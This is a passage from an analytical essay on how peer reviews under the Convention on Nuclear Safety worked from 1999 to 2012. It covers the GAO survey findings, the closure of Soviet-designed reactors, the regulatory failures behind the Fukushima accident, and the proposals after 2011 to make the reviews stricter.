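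This is still well short of an inspection, since the teams do not check whether a plant complies with national rules or grade its overall safety, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. The plant's operator and the national regulator can comment on the draft report. Only they and the IAEA receive the final version for the first 90 days, and the restriction then ends unless the host country objects, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*. A smaller team returns after about eighteen months and judges whether the plant has resolved each problem, made satisfactory progress on it or made insufficient progress.

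### Reviews by the industry

Plant operators set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after Chernobyl. It began peer reviews as a voluntary pilot programme in 1991, and members now have to host them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. WANO members are therefore reviewed whether or not their government asks for it. After Fukushima, WANO shortened the interval between reviews of a plant from six years to four, with a follow-up after two years, as its leadership explained in Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*.

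The reviewers work for other operators. At Russia's Kursk plant, for example, 27 experts from ten countries received information about the plant in advance and then spent two weeks examining its operation and management, according to Rosatom's *WANO Peer Review Started at Kursk NPP*. Reviewers judge a plant against WANO's own performance objectives and report on its strengths and weaknesses. WANO does not evaluate the plant's design or recommend design changes, the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reported.

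Few people see the results of a WANO review. WANO operates under strict confidentiality, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*, and its *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) describes keeping the results on a website for members. The member company's chief executive also receives a confidential numerical score. WANO's head told the EPRI Journal (2017) that the score was intended to make members more accountable. Switzerland's Country Review Report mentions three WANO reviews and two follow-ups at its plants but none of their findings. A manager may well be franker with fellow operators when neither the public nor a foreign government will read the result, but people who live near the plant can't tell whether it scored well or badly.

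### Documents compared with visits

A Country Group mostly has to rely on what a government tells it. An expert from another country can notice a gap in a National Report or an evasive answer, but can't interview the plant's staff or watch a control-room shift. This is a particular problem when the regulator is weak, because it may not know about faults at the plants it oversees and so can't report them.

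Visiting experts have more information than a Country Group, and in Switzerland their criticism was more detailed. The 2021 IRRS mission made twenty recommendations and suggestions, whereas the Country Groups of 2023 and 2026 each recorded a single Challenge. This is partly because an IRRS mission can also cover waste, transport and radiation in medicine. The mission also had up to two weeks to examine one country, while Group 5 had five days to review twelve countries.

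Site visits have limits too. The host knows the dates months ahead, so it has time to prepare, and it has a say in what the IAEA's teams examine. Reviewers also examine only what their remit covers. WANO's reviewers might have noticed that operators at Chernobyl broke their own rules, but the faulty control rods were a design problem and would have fallen outside their review. The Convention does cover design, and other governments can ask about it, though only on paper. A visit also doesn't guarantee that a country will correct the weaknesses it reveals. Japan hosted an IRRS mission in 2007, four years before the Fukushima accident.

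The two methods work best together. Governments are expected to describe in their National Reports how they have responded to on-site missions, so the other parties can ask about findings that the host might prefer not to discuss. In Switzerland, the visiting team identified the problem of expertise in 2021, and two successive Country Groups kept it on the agenda. This only works if a mission has taken place, and a government with a weak regulator can decline to invite the IAEA, even though the Convention obliges every party to submit a report.

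## The first reviews and the case for peer pressure, 1999 to 2010

The parties held their first four Review Meetings in 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2008. The meetings could not order improvements, so they had an effect only if governments chose to act on what they heard there or what they discovered while preparing. Lawyers and political scientists disagree about how much a treaty can achieve this way.

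### How peer pressure might change behaviour

One possible influence is reputation. GAO reported in 1997 that American officials expected the reviews to bring each country's practices before the "bar of world public opinion". But the public sees little of the reviews, so countries are judged mostly by other regulators. Those judgments can still matter to an official who will face the same colleagues again in three years. Washington wanted small review groups and long appointments for the delegates. She based this on a study of the American nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, which concluded that peer expectations have the most force in small groups that meet face to face and stay together for a long time.

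Regulators may also change a practice because they hear of a better one, and Washington thought they would more readily accept advice from people who knew the difficulties of the job. A review can also strengthen a regulator at home. If foreign experts ask why it has so few inspectors, its head can take the question to the finance ministry. Some of the benefit may come before foreign experts read a country's report, because officials who have to account for every article of the treaty may find a gap nobody had noticed.

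Günther Handl, a law professor at Tulane University, linked the treaty to the "managerial" model of compliance in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 72* (2003). Under this model, a treaty begins with modest obligations, includes as many of the relevant states as possible, and relies on repeated discussion instead of punishment. Its members gradually work out what their vague duties require and then accept more demanding ones. Handl expected this to happen with the IAEA's safety standards. The standards are only guidance, but he thought a government would find it hard to defend ignoring them if reviewers compared every country with them at every meeting. He added that this would work only if the reviews had a robust procedure, accurate information and real discussion, and if governments accepted the meetings' authority to make what were in effect new rules.

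### Why it might change very little

Sceptics point out that governments choose which treaties to join. A government will readily sign an undemanding treaty if it already does what the treaty requires, or plans to. It then complies, submits reports and attends meetings, so the treaty looks successful even if every plant would have run the same way without it. The political scientist George Downs and his colleagues developed this argument in the 1990s. It fits the American delegate's remark during the negotiations that US plants and regulators already met every obligation in the draft. Handl also cited later work in which Downs and two co-authors found that soft, inclusive treaties had on average led to less growth in cooperation than other kinds of treaty.

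A government that falls short may hear little criticism. Handl quoted the legal scholar Winfried Lang's observation that governments accept only fellow governments as judges, so real condemnation is rare. Washington gave several reasons for this. Experts may sympathise too much with a colleague's problems, hope for leniency when their own turn comes, or play down a weakness in public to avoid making nuclear energy look dangerous. Keeping the same groups together, as she preferred, could make this worse, since people who have known one another for years may be more sensitive to each other's opinion but also more forgiving. Handl preferred to rotate the membership for that reason.

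Both sides expect high attendance and thorough reports, so these can't settle the argument. If peer pressure works, it should lead at least some governments to do something expensive or unpopular that they had not already planned. If the sceptics are right, such cases should be rare and should usually turn out to have another cause.

### The first four meetings

Forty-five of the 49 parties took part in the first meeting, in April 1999, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear, Radiation and Waste Safety* (1999). Bangladesh, Mali and Moldova clearly breached the treaty by neither sending a report nor attending. Singapore sent a report but no delegates. None of the four had a nuclear power plant. The United States had ratified only three days before the meeting, too late to take part fully, but the other parties let it attend the final sessions.

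The parties agreed that their task did not include reviewing the safety of individual plants, and that they had to rely on each country to describe its own situation accurately and completely. They still found weaknesses. They asked whether some regulators were really independent and had enough money and staff. In some countries the regulator paid far lower salaries than the industry it supervised. Several governments still had to make significant improvements to their plants, and some had trouble paying for the work. Some older plants had no safety analysis that met modern standards. For plants built to earlier standards, the parties repeated the wording of Article 6 on upgrading or closing them.

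The parties named none of these countries in the published summary. They concluded that every party at the meeting was "taking steps in the right direction", which is about as lenient as Lang and Washington would have predicted. The IAEA document also contains some support for the other side. The parties observed that many governments had begun improvements while ratifying the treaty and writing their first reports. That suggests self-assessment can be useful in itself, but the parties gave no examples, and governments would naturally have reported improvements they had planned anyway.

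Membership grew steadily. By April 2002, 53 states and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear organisation, had ratified, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety recorded. Of the 56 parties, 51 attended the 2005 meeting, and its president, Linda Keen, said that with India's ratification every state with nuclear power plants was taking part, according to Scoop's *Meeting On Nuclear Power Plant Safety Ends At UN Atomic Agency* (2005). For the 2008 meeting, the parties wrote more than 4,000 questions and answered almost all of them, an IAEA official told GAO (2010).

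The parties also relaxed the restrictions on discussion. In 2005 at least one group let countries from other groups speak without having sent a written question first, and American officials who attended in 2008 saw no restrictions. The parties had less success rotating countries among the groups. The organisers assigned countries by their number of reactors, so those with nuclear plants kept meeting mostly the same colleagues. The parties introduced the current random draw only later.

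These changes were procedural, and by 2010 the parties had not added to the treaty's safety obligations. GAO found that they generally thought the text would be difficult to amend. This counts somewhat against the managerial theory, though Handl had expected the standards to harden through practice rather than through new treaty articles. Regulators' independence was still a concern in the 2008 summary, nine years after the parties first raised it. The summaries do not identify the countries, so an outsider can't tell whether the same regulators were still weak or the first ones had improved and the parties were worried about others.

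### What the members told the GAO

GAO then tried to find out whether the treaty was making reactors safer. Between October and December 2009 it sent an online questionnaire to 64 parties, and 32 responded, 19 with nuclear plants and 13 without. It promised not to reveal who said what. Its staff also interviewed representatives of 17 parties, nine of which had completed the questionnaire, so GAO heard from 40 parties in total.

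Nearly all the respondents said that the Convention had been very or somewhat useful in strengthening safety, both in their own country and worldwide. GAO pointed out that these countries operated 404 of the world's 437 reactors, and that they were similar to the countries that didn't answer in region, length of membership and other respects. But ten countries with nuclear plants did not answer. They had at most 33 reactors between them, or about three each, compared with about 21 each for those that did, so the share of reactors overstates how well the survey covered countries with nuclear plants. Small programmes are not necessarily unsafe, but any of them could be among the least safe, which are the ones the treaty most needs to reach.

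Respondents most often valued the duty to have sound nuclear laws and an independent regulator, and the duty to write a National Report. More than half said the treaty had "greatly" improved communication about safety. Three-quarters thought the reports had got better over ten years.

The interviews produced more specific claims. Representatives of China and Pakistan said that the Convention had been influential in making their regulators more independent and effective. This is the study's best evidence of a domestic effect, since governments do not usually give up control over a regulator without a reason. It would be stronger if GAO had described what the two countries changed. Russian officials said that contacts made at Review Meetings had led Russia and Finland to develop a system for their plant operators to communicate. In the United States, questions about the 2008 report led the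 government to agree to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and plant operators. Officials at the NRC, the American regulator, also said that expecting scrutiny made regulators and operators think about even routine procedures. These claims are plausible, but the example of the radiation limits shows only that foreign questions started a discussion, which required little of the American government.

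**Public access.** About two-thirds of respondents opposed letting the public watch the reviews, and some of those interviewed said that confidentiality had made their reports more comprehensive. Most still wanted the public to see more of the results. At that time, each government decided whether to publish its National Report. Thirty governments posted theirs on the IAEA's public website for the 2005 meeting, but only 26 or 28 of 60 did so for 2008 (GAO gave both figures). Eight countries, including Japan, posted a report for 2005 but not for 2008. Fewer countries published their answers to other countries' questions: three in 1999, eleven in 2002, six in 2005 and five in 2008.

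The American answers had been missing from the IAEA's site since 2002, although the NRC said it had always posted them on its own. GAO raised this with the NRC on 15 March 2010, and the answers were on the IAEA's site two days later. A domestic auditor with a specific complaint had quickly obtained what two Review Meetings had not, although it was an easy thing to ask for.

Almost half the respondents said a lack of resources had limited their work on the National Report, and half said it had limited their attendance. More than three-quarters could not send someone to every Country Group, since the groups meet at the same time. The United States spent about $725,000 on the 2008 review, while the IAEA put its own costs at nearly $118,000. The meetings are therefore cheap to run, but a small regulator still has to find people to read dozens of foreign reports and write questions about them.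 If it can't, it does little reviewing itself, though other countries still review it.

Iran was about to start its first power reactor, at Bushehr, and was the only country with a nuclear power programme that had not joined the treaty. Other governments therefore had little insight into how Iran would run the reactor. An IAEA mission visited in early 2010 and recommended that Iran join. Russia was building the reactor, and its foreign ministry officials told GAO that it might make further help conditional on Iran's membership. This would have been a material sanction of the kind that the negotiators had left out of the treaty.

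Countries did not have to include common measures of safety in their reports, and half the respondents thought this made the Convention less useful. GAO suggested borrowing from WANO, which publishes indicators such as the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns. The State Department agreed in general but doubted that so many countries could settle on measures that meant the same thing everywhere. Agreement would probably have been difficult, but without common measures nobody could tell from the reviews whether a country's plants were safer in 2008 than in 1999.

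That left GAO relying on members' opinions. The questions on usefulness in GAO's questionnaire began with "In your opinion". In one item of *Benefits of the Convention*, GAO asked how much the treaty had improved opportunities to influence other parties to make their plants safer. A respondent could answer "greatly improved" without knowing of any plant that had changed. Many respondents were probably the officials who write the reports and travel to Vienna, and people tend to think their own work is worthwhile. But these officials also knew more about the reviews than anyone else, so their answers are good evidence that regulators talked more and found the exchange useful.

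The answers are much weaker evidence of whether the convention prevented accidents or improved plants. Nearly every country with reactors had joined, so GAO had no similar group of non-members for comparison. Foreign aid, WANO reviews and IAEA missions during the same years could also explain any improvements. A better test would examine a costly decision that some members made and others in a similar position did not.

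### The closure of the older Soviet-designed reactors

Eastern Europe provided such a test. In March 1999 GAO told Congress that the United States regarded the Convention as one of its chief policy instruments for countries with Soviet-designed reactors. Western experts worried most about two designs. The RBMK, the type used at Chernobyl, has no containment structure to hold in radioactive material after a severe accident. The VVER-440/230 is an early pressurised-water reactor that safety experts also considered inherently unsafe. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia together had eight reactors of these types and had closed them all by the end of 2009.

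| Country | Reactors | Type | Closed | Joined the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Kozloduy 1 and 2 | VVER-440/230 | 31 December 2002 | 2007 |
| Bulgaria | Kozloduy 3 and 4 | VVER-440/230 | 31 December 2006 | 2007 |
| Lithuania | Ignalina 1 | RBMK | 31 December 2004 | 2004 |
| Lithuania | Ignalina 2 | RBMK | 31 December 2009 | 2004 |
| Slovakia | Bohunice V1, unit 1 | VVER-440/230 | 31 December 2006 | 2004 |
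| Slovakia | Bohunice V1, unit 2 | VVER-440/230 | 31 December 2008 | 2004 |

These decisions were costly, since Ignalina had supplied most of Lithuania's electricity. But European Union officials told GAO that the Union had secured the closures by making them a condition of membership, and that the Convention was never intended to close unsafe Soviet-designed reactors. The officials had an interest in crediting the Union, but the timing supports their account, since Bulgaria shut Kozloduy 3 and 4 the day before it joined.

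Belonging to the Convention was not enough to make a government close a Soviet-designed reactor, as Russia shows. Bulgaria, Lithuania, Slovakia and Russia had all been parties since the Convention took effect, so they had the same duties and went through the same reviews. But Russia was not applying to join the Union, and in 2010 it was still running 11 RBMKs. Its regulators told GAO that all of them had received adequate safety upgrades and would continue to operate for the foreseeable future. Armenia, a party since 1998, also kept its one Soviet-designed reactor. The comparison with Russia is imperfect because Russia is a much larger country with its own reactor industry.

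Ukraine shut the last working reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000, more than two years after it joined the Convention. But it had agreed to close the plant in a 1995 deal with the G7 countries and the European Commission, before the treaty took effect.

Foreign aid alone does not explain the pattern well either. The United States and 20 other countries and organisations contributed $1.9 billion to improve safety in countries with Soviet-designed reactors. Much of the American money paid for equipment and training that made reactors safer to run. By September 2009 the US Department of Energy had spent about $180 million in Russia, which kept its RBMKs, and about $45 million in all of Central and Eastern Europe. The European Union helped Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia pay to dismantle their plants, but this aid was part of the membership bargain.

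Aid probably did more for the reactors that stayed open, and the Convention may have indirectly helped to attract it. A Ukrainian official told GAO that the reviews had made other countries more aware of the problems at Ukraine's ageing reactors, which could have encouraged them to pay for repairs. The reviews can explain only part of the aid, though. By the end of 1998, before the first Review Meeting, the European Union had already allocated more than half of the roughly $1.9 billion it budgeted for nuclear safety in the former Soviet states between 1991 and 2006.

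The Convention could still have contributed to the closures by giving regulators a standard to cite, or by making it embarrassing to defend an old plant. The parties' 1999 reminder about Article 6 is some evidence of this, but it named no reactor and set no date. The European Union named reactors and set dates, and it could withhold membership, which the three governments badly wanted.

The State Department objected that GAO was blaming the Convention for lacking a power its members had never meant it to have. The department wrote that if an international body could close a dangerous reactor in Russia, it could also override the NRC and close one in the United States.

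## What the reviews had missed at Fukushima, 2011

Western governments had worried most about Soviet-designed reactors, but the next major accident happened in Japan. Japan had about fifty reactors and the money to improve them. It was a member of the Convention, had cooperated with the reviews, and in 2007 had invited foreign experts to examine its regulator.

### The wave and the warnings

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running, and they shut down automatically, as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so pumps have to keep cooling it. The plant lost its connection to the grid, and a tsunami of up to 15 metres then knocked out all but one of its back-up diesel generators. Four of the six units had only batteries left, which last for hours rather than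 days.

*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (Burns, 2012) recounts that reactor 1 lost adequate cooling within hours, reactor 3 within 36 hours and reactor 2 within 71. The fuel in all three was damaged, and hydrogen escaping from it exploded. The government told people as far as 30 kilometres away to leave. The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,000 people, but by 2012 nobody had attributed a death to radiation from the plant.

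The generators and the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling stood too low. *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Čavoški, 2013) reports that when the plant was first licensed in 1966, its designers allowed for a wave of 3.1 metres, the highest recorded at a port 40 kilometres away after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. In 2002, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the estimate to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. TEPCO moved some equipment at reactor 6 higher but left most of the pumps, generators and switchboards between zero and 5.8 metres above sea level. The only generator that survived the tsunami was at reactor 6, on higher ground, and it helped the staff make reactors 5 and 6 safe.

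Japan had plenty of evidence of larger tsunamis, which was good reason to doubt the estimate of 5.7 metres for Fukushima Daiichi. A tsunami in 1896 reached 38 metres on the Sanriku coast and killed more than 22,000 people. Another, in 869, was about as high as the one in 2011 or slightly lower. These records did not show exactly how high the water would rise at the plant, because wave heights vary greatly along a coast. In 2011 the water rose to 39 metres at one village and about 15 at the plant.

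According to Čavoški, TEPCO itself calculated that the plant should be able to withstand a wave of more than 15 metres, but it did not change the defences. She attributes this figure to the 2002 method, which is hard to reconcile with the 5.7 metres that the same method produced. The regulator also had warnings in the tsunami assessments that TEPCO sent it after 2002, in September 2009 and again in March 2011, but each time it gave no specific instructions. In its 2015 final report on the accident, the IAEA criticised TEPCO for ignoring warnings and found that the authorities had known of the earthquake and tsunami threat, the International Business Times reported.

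### A regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

In 2001, the government created the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear energy. The minister, not NISA, issued and revoked licences and set the technical rules. Some of NISA's staff were career officials whom METI had recruited from university and moved between departments every few years. They had a reason not to upset the ministry's energy planners, who might soon be their colleagues.

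Japan could argue that this arrangement met Article 8's requirement of "an effective separation" between regulation and promotion. By law, NISA had only safety functions, and a different METI agency was responsible for promoting energy. If safety and promotion conflicted, the law required the minister to put safety first. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside METI, also checked NISA's licensing work.

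This separated the two functions on paper, but the same minister oversaw both and decided what to do when they conflicted. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) observed that NISA was supposedly independent but strongly influenced by METI. NISA also did some promotion itself. According to press reports that Čavoški cites, it asked power companies to arrange for people to ask pro-nuclear questions at government seminars.

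In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described NISA's independence from politicians, the ministries promoting nuclear power and the companies as "a mockery". It considered this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that supervision effectively stops.

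The commission found, for example, that NISA accepted an interim TEPCO assessment of earthquake safety that covered the reactor building and only seven of the plant's many other important safety systems. The assessment showed that the plant needed many reinforcements to meet new guidelines, but NISA let the remaining checks wait until 2016. The commission also found that NISA had adopted the civil engineers' tsunami method without checking that it was valid, although the power companies had been improperly involved in writing it.

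### What Japan told the other parties

In September 2010, six months before the accident, Japan completed its National Report for the fifth Review Meeting. The report declared that "Japan has ensured implementation of the CNS" (the Convention). *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) concludes from what became known afterwards that Japan apparently did not uphold the treaty's provisions on licensing and oversight, especially those on an independent regulator and safe sites. The meeting opened on 4 April 2011, less than four weeks after the tsunami, so the other governments already had Japan's assurance when the accident disproved it.

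Japan's reports did disclose that NISA was part of METI, so any foreign regulator who read them could have asked how a minister who promoted nuclear power could also be the licensing authority. But the reports presented the arrangement as a safeguard, stressing that NISA's duties did not include promotion.

Japan had also reported a scandal. In 2000 METI learned that TEPCO had falsified records of its own inspections. It passed the case to NISA, which took two years to make it public. It also emerged in 2002 that TEPCO had faked a leak test of a reactor containment in 1991 and 1992, while government inspectors were present. In its report for the 2005 Review Meeting, Japan blamed the falsified records on unclear procedures, a lack of criteria for judging cracks, and penalties that were too weak. Čavoški saw this explanation as an attempt to excuse the regulator. The report was at least a partial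 admission, and it gave the other parties good reason to ask why inspectors had missed the fraud and why the public was not told for two years.

The parties discussed the independence of regulators in general at that meeting. Because the debates are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether anyone challenged Japan about NISA. If someone did, it had no visible effect, since NISA remained part of METI until after the accident.

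In 2015, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, concluded that Japan had been unprepared because it believed its plants were safe (World Nuclear News, *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*, 2015). His report drew on about 180 experts from 42 countries. They used the safety standards in place at the time of the accident as their reference (Flory, *Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, 2015), so Japan could not object that it had been judged by rules written with hindsight. A government that believes its plants are safe will write a reassuring National Report in good faith, and other governments then have to find reasons for doubt that the report's writers did not see.

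### The 2007 mission

The foreign experts who visited NISA in June 2007 had a better chance of finding the problems than readers of a National Report. Ten regulators from nine countries, supported by IAEA staff, spent six days interviewing officials and watched an inspection at a nuclear plant. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led the team.

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) found NISA "effectively independent" of the agency that promoted energy, as the IAEA's standard required. It suggested only that the law could make this clearer. Čavoški writes that the mission had raised concerns about NISA, which Japan then ignored. That is true of some of the mission's other findings, but not of NISA's separation from the promoters of nuclear power, on which her case under Article 8 depends.

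NISA was still part of METI when the accident happened four years later. The IAEA then called for a more independent system of regulation, and the Japanese government responded by planning to take NISA out of METI, The Japan Times reported.

The 2007 team also had the impression that NISA tended to overrule the power companies instead of listening to them, and it encouraged the two sides to build mutual trust. The Diet's commission found instead that the companies had far too much influence. Both may have been partly right, since a regulator can dictate the details of equipment and still give way on expensive questions, but NISA did not need to trust TEPCO more.

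On some other points the team was close to the causes of the accident:

- **Severe accidents.** Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those its plants were designed to withstand, because it considered the plants safe enough already. Companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The team suggested that NISA continue developing a systematic approach to them.
- **Foreign experience.** Japanese companies and regulators seemed to have difficulty seeing the relevance of foreign incidents until something similar happened at home. The team recommended that NISA use inspections and enforcement to make sure companies learned from other plants.
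- **Divided responsibility.** The duties of NISA, the Nuclear Safety Commission and a third body that carried out some inspections "seem intertwined". The team recommended clarifying the roles of NISA and the commission, and gave this high priority.
- **Staff.** The team recommended better training for inspectors and a plan showing how many people NISA needed. It also suggested that NISA reconsider how often it rotated its senior managers.

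The team had recognised the attitude that Amano later blamed, but it raised its concern about severe accidents only as a suggestion, not a recommendation. Its summary praised Japan's comprehensive legal framework and the thorough investigation of major events, so a minister who read only the summary would have had little cause for alarm.

Japan acted on little of this before the accident, and it did not ask the IAEA for a follow-up visit. In 2016 another IAEA team found that regulation had improved under a new, more independent regulator but that inspections and staff skills still needed work. According to Phys.org's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted that team, said that the 2007 mission had also raised the problem with inspections and that Japan had never acted on it.

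### Did Japan break the treaty?

Čavoški argues that Japan was responsible for a wrongful act under international law because it breached an obligation under the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the conduct can be attributed to the state. Her main difficulty is that the convention mostly requires "appropriate" steps without saying what they are. She therefore interprets it using the IAEA's safety standards, which represent an international consensus on what a high level of safety involves and which governments rely on heavily. If Japan fell well below those standards, she reasons, its steps were not appropriate.

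Her case focuses on four articles. On Article 8, NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and could not issue licences itself. Article 17 required Japan to evaluate anything about a site that could affect a plant's safety, and to repeat the evaluation as necessary. The IAEA's siting standard called for historical and prehistoric records of natural disasters, and Japan's records included waves much higher than 5.7 metres. Under Article 18, the plant should have had several reliable layers of protection, but one flood disabled nearly all its back-up power. Under Article 6, Japan should have made all reasonably practicable improvements to a plant that had been running since 1971.

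TEPCO was a private company, but that would not excuse the government. Čavoški cites the International Court of Justice, which held in a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay that a state's duty of care includes vigilance in enforcing its rules and supervising private operators. NISA's failure to respond to TEPCO's tsunami assessments is a good example of a lapse in that vigilance. Čavoški also asks whether Japan broke the 1986 notification treaty, because it did not tell other countries about a release of contaminated water into the sea until minutes after it had begun.

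Japan would have had defenses against a claim that it had breached the Convention. The drafters chose not to make the IAEA's standards binding, and a lawyer could object that Čavoški makes them binding by reading them into the word "appropriate". Article 17 requires a country to evaluate a site, which Japan had done using a method its own engineers had approved, and a wrong result is not necessarily a breach. On Article 8, Japan could have cited the 2007 mission's report, in which senior foreign regulators accepted NISA as effectively independent. Article 6 leaves each government to judge which improvements are practicable.

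The case under Article 17 is probably the strongest because it does not depend on hindsight. An honest mistake about wave height might be excusable, but TEPCO had calculated a much higher figure and NISA had received assessments without acting on them. The Article 8 case persuasively describes how NISA worked, but the IAEA's earlier approval would make it harder to win. Čavoški varies in how firmly she states the conclusion, writing in one place that NISA's deficiencies "may demonstrate" a lack of due care and in another that Japan's breach is evident.

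No court has considered any of this, because the Convention provides for none, and when Čavoški wrote, no state had accused Japan of a breach. She suggests that governments with nuclear plants did not want to set a precedent that could be used against them. Governments had also not pursued the Soviet Union over Chernobyl. A country can therefore probably fall well short of the treaty's requirements without a formal objection from any other party, even after an accident.

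### Would stricter reviews have made a difference?

A bolder foreign regulator could have asked Japan how high a wave each coastal plant could withstand and how that compared with the tsunamis of 869 and 1896. Asking this required no secret information. But Japan would probably have replied that an approved method gave 5.7 metres for Fukushima Daiichi, and the regulator would have needed TEPCO's internal calculations to show that this was wrong. The question would also have had to come in the 2008 review or earlier, because the 2010 report preceded the tsunami by only six months, too little time to build a high sea wall.

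If reviewers had asked whether a single flood could disable all the back-up generators, TEPCO might have moved some of them uphill, as it had partly done at reactor 6. That would have been cheaper and quicker than building a wall.

Persistent questions about the regulator's independence might have achieved more. The other parties could see that the regulator was part of METI, and officials from China and Pakistan told GAO that the Convention had helped make their own regulators more independent. But METI had more to lose from reform than from an awkward meeting in Vienna, and after 2007 it could have answered critics by quoting the IAEA's approval.

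Japan had already voluntarily hosted a mission to its regulator, NISA. A compulsory mission would presumably have applied the same standard and reached the same conclusion. A compulsory follow-up would have been more useful, because a team returning in 2009 or 2010 could have asked why NISA had not acted on inspections, severe accidents and foreign experience, and its report would have been available for the next Review Meeting.

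A mission would have been less likely to find the weak tsunami defences. The 2007 team visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, weeks before an earthquake damaged it. The IAEA sent experts to investigate, and a second team of twelve came in early 2008. They met TEPCO, the regulators, geologists and seismologists, and concentrated on earthquake safety, fire and the condition of the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Follow-up IAEA mission publishes findings* (2008). Three years before the accident, foreign specialists in natural hazards were therefore talking to the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, but about a different plant and a different hazard. To catch the problem, the IAEA would have needed to review tsunami defences at every coastal site, with access to the owner's calculations.

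The IAEA's standards already called for an independent regulator and for the use of historical records in assessing sites. Making them binding would have strengthened Čavoški's legal case, but it would not necessarily have changed NISA, because the 2007 team had judged that NISA met the relevant standard. It also would not have raised the estimate of the wave as long as Japan decided whether its own method met the standard. The evidence from Japan supports the conclusion of Burns, a former general counsel of the American regulator, that the accident revealed no gap in the principles of nuclear safety, only a need for more vigilance in applying them.

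All three changes together would have had a better chance, especially if someone outside Japan could have set a deadline and imposed a penalty for missing it. No organisation had the influence over Japan that the European Union had over its future members. Giving the IAEA such power would have created the international regulator that governments had refused in 1994.

### What the reviewers could fairly have been expected to find

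Defenders of the Convention can reply that its reviews were never meant to audit plants. The parties agreed in 1999 that they would not assess the safety of individual plants, and the IAEA described its missions to regulators as "neither an inspection nor an audit". On this view, diplomats and regulators in Vienna were not to blame for missing a low-lying generator on the Japanese coast, because TEPCO was responsible for the generator and NISA for checking it.

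This defence is fair for the generators and the sea wall, but it doesn't cover the regulator. Articles 7 and 8 deal with whether a country has a competent and independent regulator, and a Country Group can examine that without visiting a plant. The reviews failed to correct Japan's weak regulator, although the other parties knew that it was part of METI and that TEPCO had deceived it.

The reviewers may also have shared some of Japan's assumptions. Amano warned in his foreword to the IAEA report that some of the factors behind the accident were not unique to Japan. After the accident, an American task force recommended twelve sets of changes to the American system, and the European Union found that many of its plants needed improvements, though neither saw a need to close any plants immediately. Experts from those countries had been reading Japan's reports for more than ten years, and they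 were unlikely to criticise Japan for neglecting a danger they had not fully dealt with at home.

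## Attempts to make the reviews stricter, 2011 to 2015

When the parties met in Vienna on 4 April 2011, engineers at Fukushima Daiichi were still struggling to cool the damaged reactors. Amano told the delegates that the meeting could not be business as usual. The Dutch government's account to its parliament, Directoraat-generaal voor Energie, Telecom en Markten's *Verslagen van de 5e toetsingsconferentie van het Verdrag inzake Nucleaire Veiligheid* (2011), suggests that much of the meeting went ahead as usual.

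The Netherlands presented its own report on 8 April. One minister had recently taken over nuclear policy, legislation and licensing, and he hoped to license a new power plant before his term ended. The Country Group asked how this fitted with his independent role as head of the regulatory authority. Japan had much the same problem with METI. The delegation replied that the government left decisions about investing in nuclear power entirely to the market. Nobody commented or asked a follow-up question. The rapporteur's list of challenges for the Netherlands included coordination between the ministry and its inspectors, but not the minister's two roles.

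The parties agreed to hold an Extraordinary Meeting in August 2012 on the lessons of the accident and the effectiveness of the Convention, but some governments already wanted to go further.

### Compulsory missions become a voluntary plan

Soon after the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's review missions and safety standards compulsory, according to Hibbs, and the agency made similar proposals. In June 2011, Amano suggested to a conference of ministers that international teams could review about one nuclear plant in ten over three years. Governments would have lost the choice of whether to invite foreign experts.

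The Directoraat-generaal voor Energie, Telecom en Markten reported that delegates at that conference generally thought the existing rules were adequate but too optional. They wanted every country to apply the IAEA's standards and host its missions, with international oversight of whether countries acted on the recommendations. Such oversight would have directly addressed Japan's neglect of the 2007 mission's advice. But the delegates also wanted to preserve national sovereignty over nuclear safety. These aims seem hard to reconcile, because oversight changes little if a government can still refuse the overseers' advice.

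China, India and the United States rejected the compulsory proposals as an intrusion on their sovereignty. The United States alone had 104 reactors, so a compulsory system without it would have left out about a quarter of the world's total.

The ministers asked Amano for an action plan instead. The IAEA's Board approved it on 13 September 2011, and all 151 member states endorsed it at the General Conference later that month. As Burns described it, the plan had twelve main actions. Countries would reassess their plants in light of Fukushima and strengthen their regulators, plant operators and emergency planning. The IAEA would strengthen its peer reviews and re-examine its standards, and countries with nuclear plants would voluntarily host missions.

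Burns considered this approach modest but pragmatic. Its weakness is that it depends on less vigilant governments to volunteer, and even a government that hosts a mission may not ask for a follow-up, as Japan had shown.

### The Extraordinary Meeting of 2012

Three months before the Extraordinary Meeting opened on 27 August 2012, the parties submitted special reports on what they had learned from Fukushima. Proposals to amend the treaty did not get enough support. The parties instead revised the guidelines for National Reports, asking governments to say more about how they used the IAEA's standards and what they had done about the findings of on-site missions. They also set up a working group, open to every party, to suggest ways to make the Convention more effective and transparent.

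These changes gave reviewers more to ask about, but they created no new legal duties, and a government could still decline to host a mission.

### The Swiss amendment

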